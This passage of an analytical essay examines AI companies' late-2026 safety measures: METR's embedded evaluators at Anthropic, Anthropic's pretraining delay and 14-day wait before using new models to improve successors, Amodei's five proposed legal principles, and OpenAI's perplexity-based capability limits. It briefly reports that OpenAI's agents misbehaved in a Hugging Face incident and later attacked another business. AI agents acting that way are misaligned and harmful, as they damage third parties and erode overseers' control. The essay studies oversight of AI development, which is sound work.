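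These terms came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over this, though one person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, so readers should be able to judge how close that access comes to an employee's.

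Before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to do the job. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Financial auditors would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

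The small number of evaluators is also a problem. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks, which Amodei had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Andrew Trask's figures for *Pacing the Frontier* imply that Anthropic had roughly 5,600 employees on LinkedIn, or more than 900 for each METR evaluator. Another security specialist quoted in the same article, however, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

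Gyges's objection about authority seems the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's main protection is publicity, since people would notice if its evaluators left or complained about what they had not been allowed to see. This might be enough while Anthropic depends on its reputation for safety, but it would be weak protection at a company that didn't.

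Less is known about OpenAI's evaluators. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were giving evaluators some access, but not all the employee-like access they had promised. He blamed the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, and the expense and inconvenience of the arrangement.

### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced what Anthropic had done since September. The most important step was postponing pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then.

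Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic was using the time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, or how closely their behavior matches what their developers intend. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities.

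Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling new models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to start pretraining. Customers will therefore notice the delay only if a later model arrives late.

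The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would lose part of its lead if its rivals did not slow down too. That would be compliance even when it sets the company back, the hardest of the five levels to reach. But Anthropic announced the delay only after it had begun, and had not promised beforehand to delay under particular conditions. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the original start date. METR could help by confirming when the work was due to start and that it did not begin before January.

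### Five principles and a waiting period

Amodei argued that voluntary steps were not enough. He proposed five principles for a US law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They publicly report serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed outside organisation tests and audits models, and the authorities can block those that are unacceptably dangerous.
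3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement that needs no human involvement. Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research to make the next one more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.

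Suppose a company using its current models needs 120 days to develop a successor. With its new model, it could do the same work in 60 days, or in 12 if the model is exceptionally good at research. During the waiting period, the company continues at its old speed. The table shows the total time needed to develop the successor.

| Waiting period | New model needs 60 days | New model needs 12 days |
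|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

With a 90-day wait, for example, the company finishes three quarters of the work at its old speed. It then uses the new model to finish the last quarter in 15 days or in 3, depending on how much the model speeds up the work. So the waiting period has the largest effect when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is needed. In these examples, Anthropic's 14-day trial delays the work by only a week or two, a much smaller sacrifice than the law he proposes would require.

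Mowshowitz supports the five principles but worries that some companies would treat them as paperwork. He does not see how a law could require honest risk reports from a company that wanted to get around it. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework, written to comply with California's SB 53, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He thinks this shows that companies can submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

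### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if the superintelligence shares human values, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

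Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which they called OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small units, usually words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next unit. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the *N* units that actually came next, then

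perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct unit a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5, so a lower score is better.

Pachocki has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/100. The first treats the word as one unit and has a perplexity of 100 on it. The second splits it into two units, gives each a probability of 1/10, and has a perplexity of 10. The second looks far more capable, although both predicted the word equally well. The companies could mostly solve this by scoring every model on the same unpublished text and averaging over characters instead of units.

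A more serious weakness, which Pachocki also acknowledged, is that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, believes that recent advances in areas like hacking have come mostly from training after pretraining. If so, a model could become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity barely changed. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and it might have to rely mainly on those.

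Diario TI reports that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is an assurance game problem, and OpenAI's promise to publish its own perplexity figures solves only a small part of it. Amodei welcomed the promise as a step towards a common yardstick. The two companies disagree mainly about who should enforce the limits. Amodei wants Congress to give the government that power, whereas Altman and Brockman propose standards shared between companies, with no specific role for the government.

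### What each company had promised by December

The table lists the main promises and actions. "Outside check" means someone other than the company who could confirm that it had kept its promises.

| Company | Promise or action | Date in 2026 | Condition | Outside check | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | 12 September | None | METR, subject to redactions | Started by 15 October, without full access |
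| OpenAI | Match Anthropic on evaluators | Mid-September | None | Terms unclear | Some access, according to Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI | Pause training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Until it is confident in added safeguards | None known | Carried out, by its own account |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and outside auditors | 29 September | None | The auditors, once hired | Auditors due by the end of December |
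| Anthropic | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | 30 November | Longer if safety work falls short | METR could check | Under way until at least January |
| Anthropic | Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next | 30 November | Applies to models that advance the state of the art | METR could check | On trial |
| OpenAI | Publish its perplexity over time | November | None | None, as its code is private | Promised |
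| OpenAI | Never build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | 30 November | None | No test proposed | Statement of intent |

None of these promises is the kind of conditional pledge protesters had requested. Anthropic and OpenAI acted without waiting for anyone, and neither named a rival whose agreement would lead it to do more.

Google, Meta and xAI did less in public. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the day after Pichai signed the accord. 9to5Google reported that Google gave only a limited group access at first. Google was also discussing the shared standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had delayed Muse. UA.News reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, publicly warned against handing society over to AI, but he announced no new policy. Musk's support for a slowdown is not known to have led to any change at xAI apart from the accord.

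### What caused the change

The Hugging Face incident best explains OpenAI's first pauses, and Altman gave it as the reason. OpenAI had to find out what had gone wrong before it could safely run similar agents again. The agents' later misbehaviour explains the September pause better than Amodei's essay does, since Amodei had not asked OpenAI to stop.

Amodei's motives are less clear. He gave the incident as one of his two reasons for writing in September, but said that no incident had caused the November delay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before the first essay, and ABC News links his warning to the leaders' sudden agreement. Amodei did not cite Coxon as a reason, though an executive would have little incentive to credit an employee who had accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

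The influence of the employees who stayed is easier to trace. Amodei borrowed his title from *Pacing the Frontier* and linked to the statement, which hundreds of his staff had signed. He had signed it too, so the employees may have only strengthened a view he already held.

Amodei describes another way employees influence companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but the effect on its rivals would be the same.

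There is less evidence that outside campaigners made a difference. Trazzi's group wanted each chief executive to promise a pause if every rival stopped too, but Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He has not said whether he would support one that included everyone, and Mowshowitz would like him to. The campaigners may still have helped indirectly by making voters more worried about AI.

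Work on embedding evaluators may already have been partly under way. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during the previous year, so giving it an office was a large step in an existing relationship.

Expected regulation probably explains much of the November essay. The Democrats had just won large victories in the midterm elections and would take control of Congress in January 2027, which made a safety law more likely. Amodei gave legislators five principles he wanted a law to follow, and he presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that the company believed in them. The election would also explain why he published the principles at the end of November and not in September.

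The stock market could have encouraged or discouraged a slowdown. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and investors usually dislike delays. But a reputation for safety may help Anthropic win business customers, and admitting risks early may protect it from lawsuits later. Its shares rose on the day the essay came out, although they had fallen the week before and other news may have moved them. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. It gave up an early chance to raise money from the public, but it might also have expected a poor response from investors because its agents had recently attacked another business.

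### The charge of self-interest

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes regulation to benefit itself. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get favourable rules.

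The critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. One dispute was over whether the federal law would override stricter state laws. A weak federal law that prevented California from passing a strong one could let every large AI company avoid stricter rules. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that a senior Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft after the leak.

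Amodei's November proposal answers some of this criticism. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Neither position makes business easier for Anthropic. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while the AI debate is taking place in public.

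Like OpenAI, Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. These would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His safety argument for the bills is that the United States has more room to slow down if China is further behind, but Anthropic would benefit even if that argument were wrong.

But not all of the five principles would favour large companies. The waiting period would mostly burden the leading companies, because it applies to models that greatly advance capability, and companies give up the most by waiting when those models are good at research. A competitor that was catching up could keep going while Anthropic waited, so this would be a strange rule for Anthropic to propose if it wanted only to protect its position.

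Anthropic could make its case more convincing by committing to a 60-day wait before it knows how useful its next model will be. It is currently free to end the 14-day trial if that model turns out to be so good at research that the company would lose a lot by waiting.
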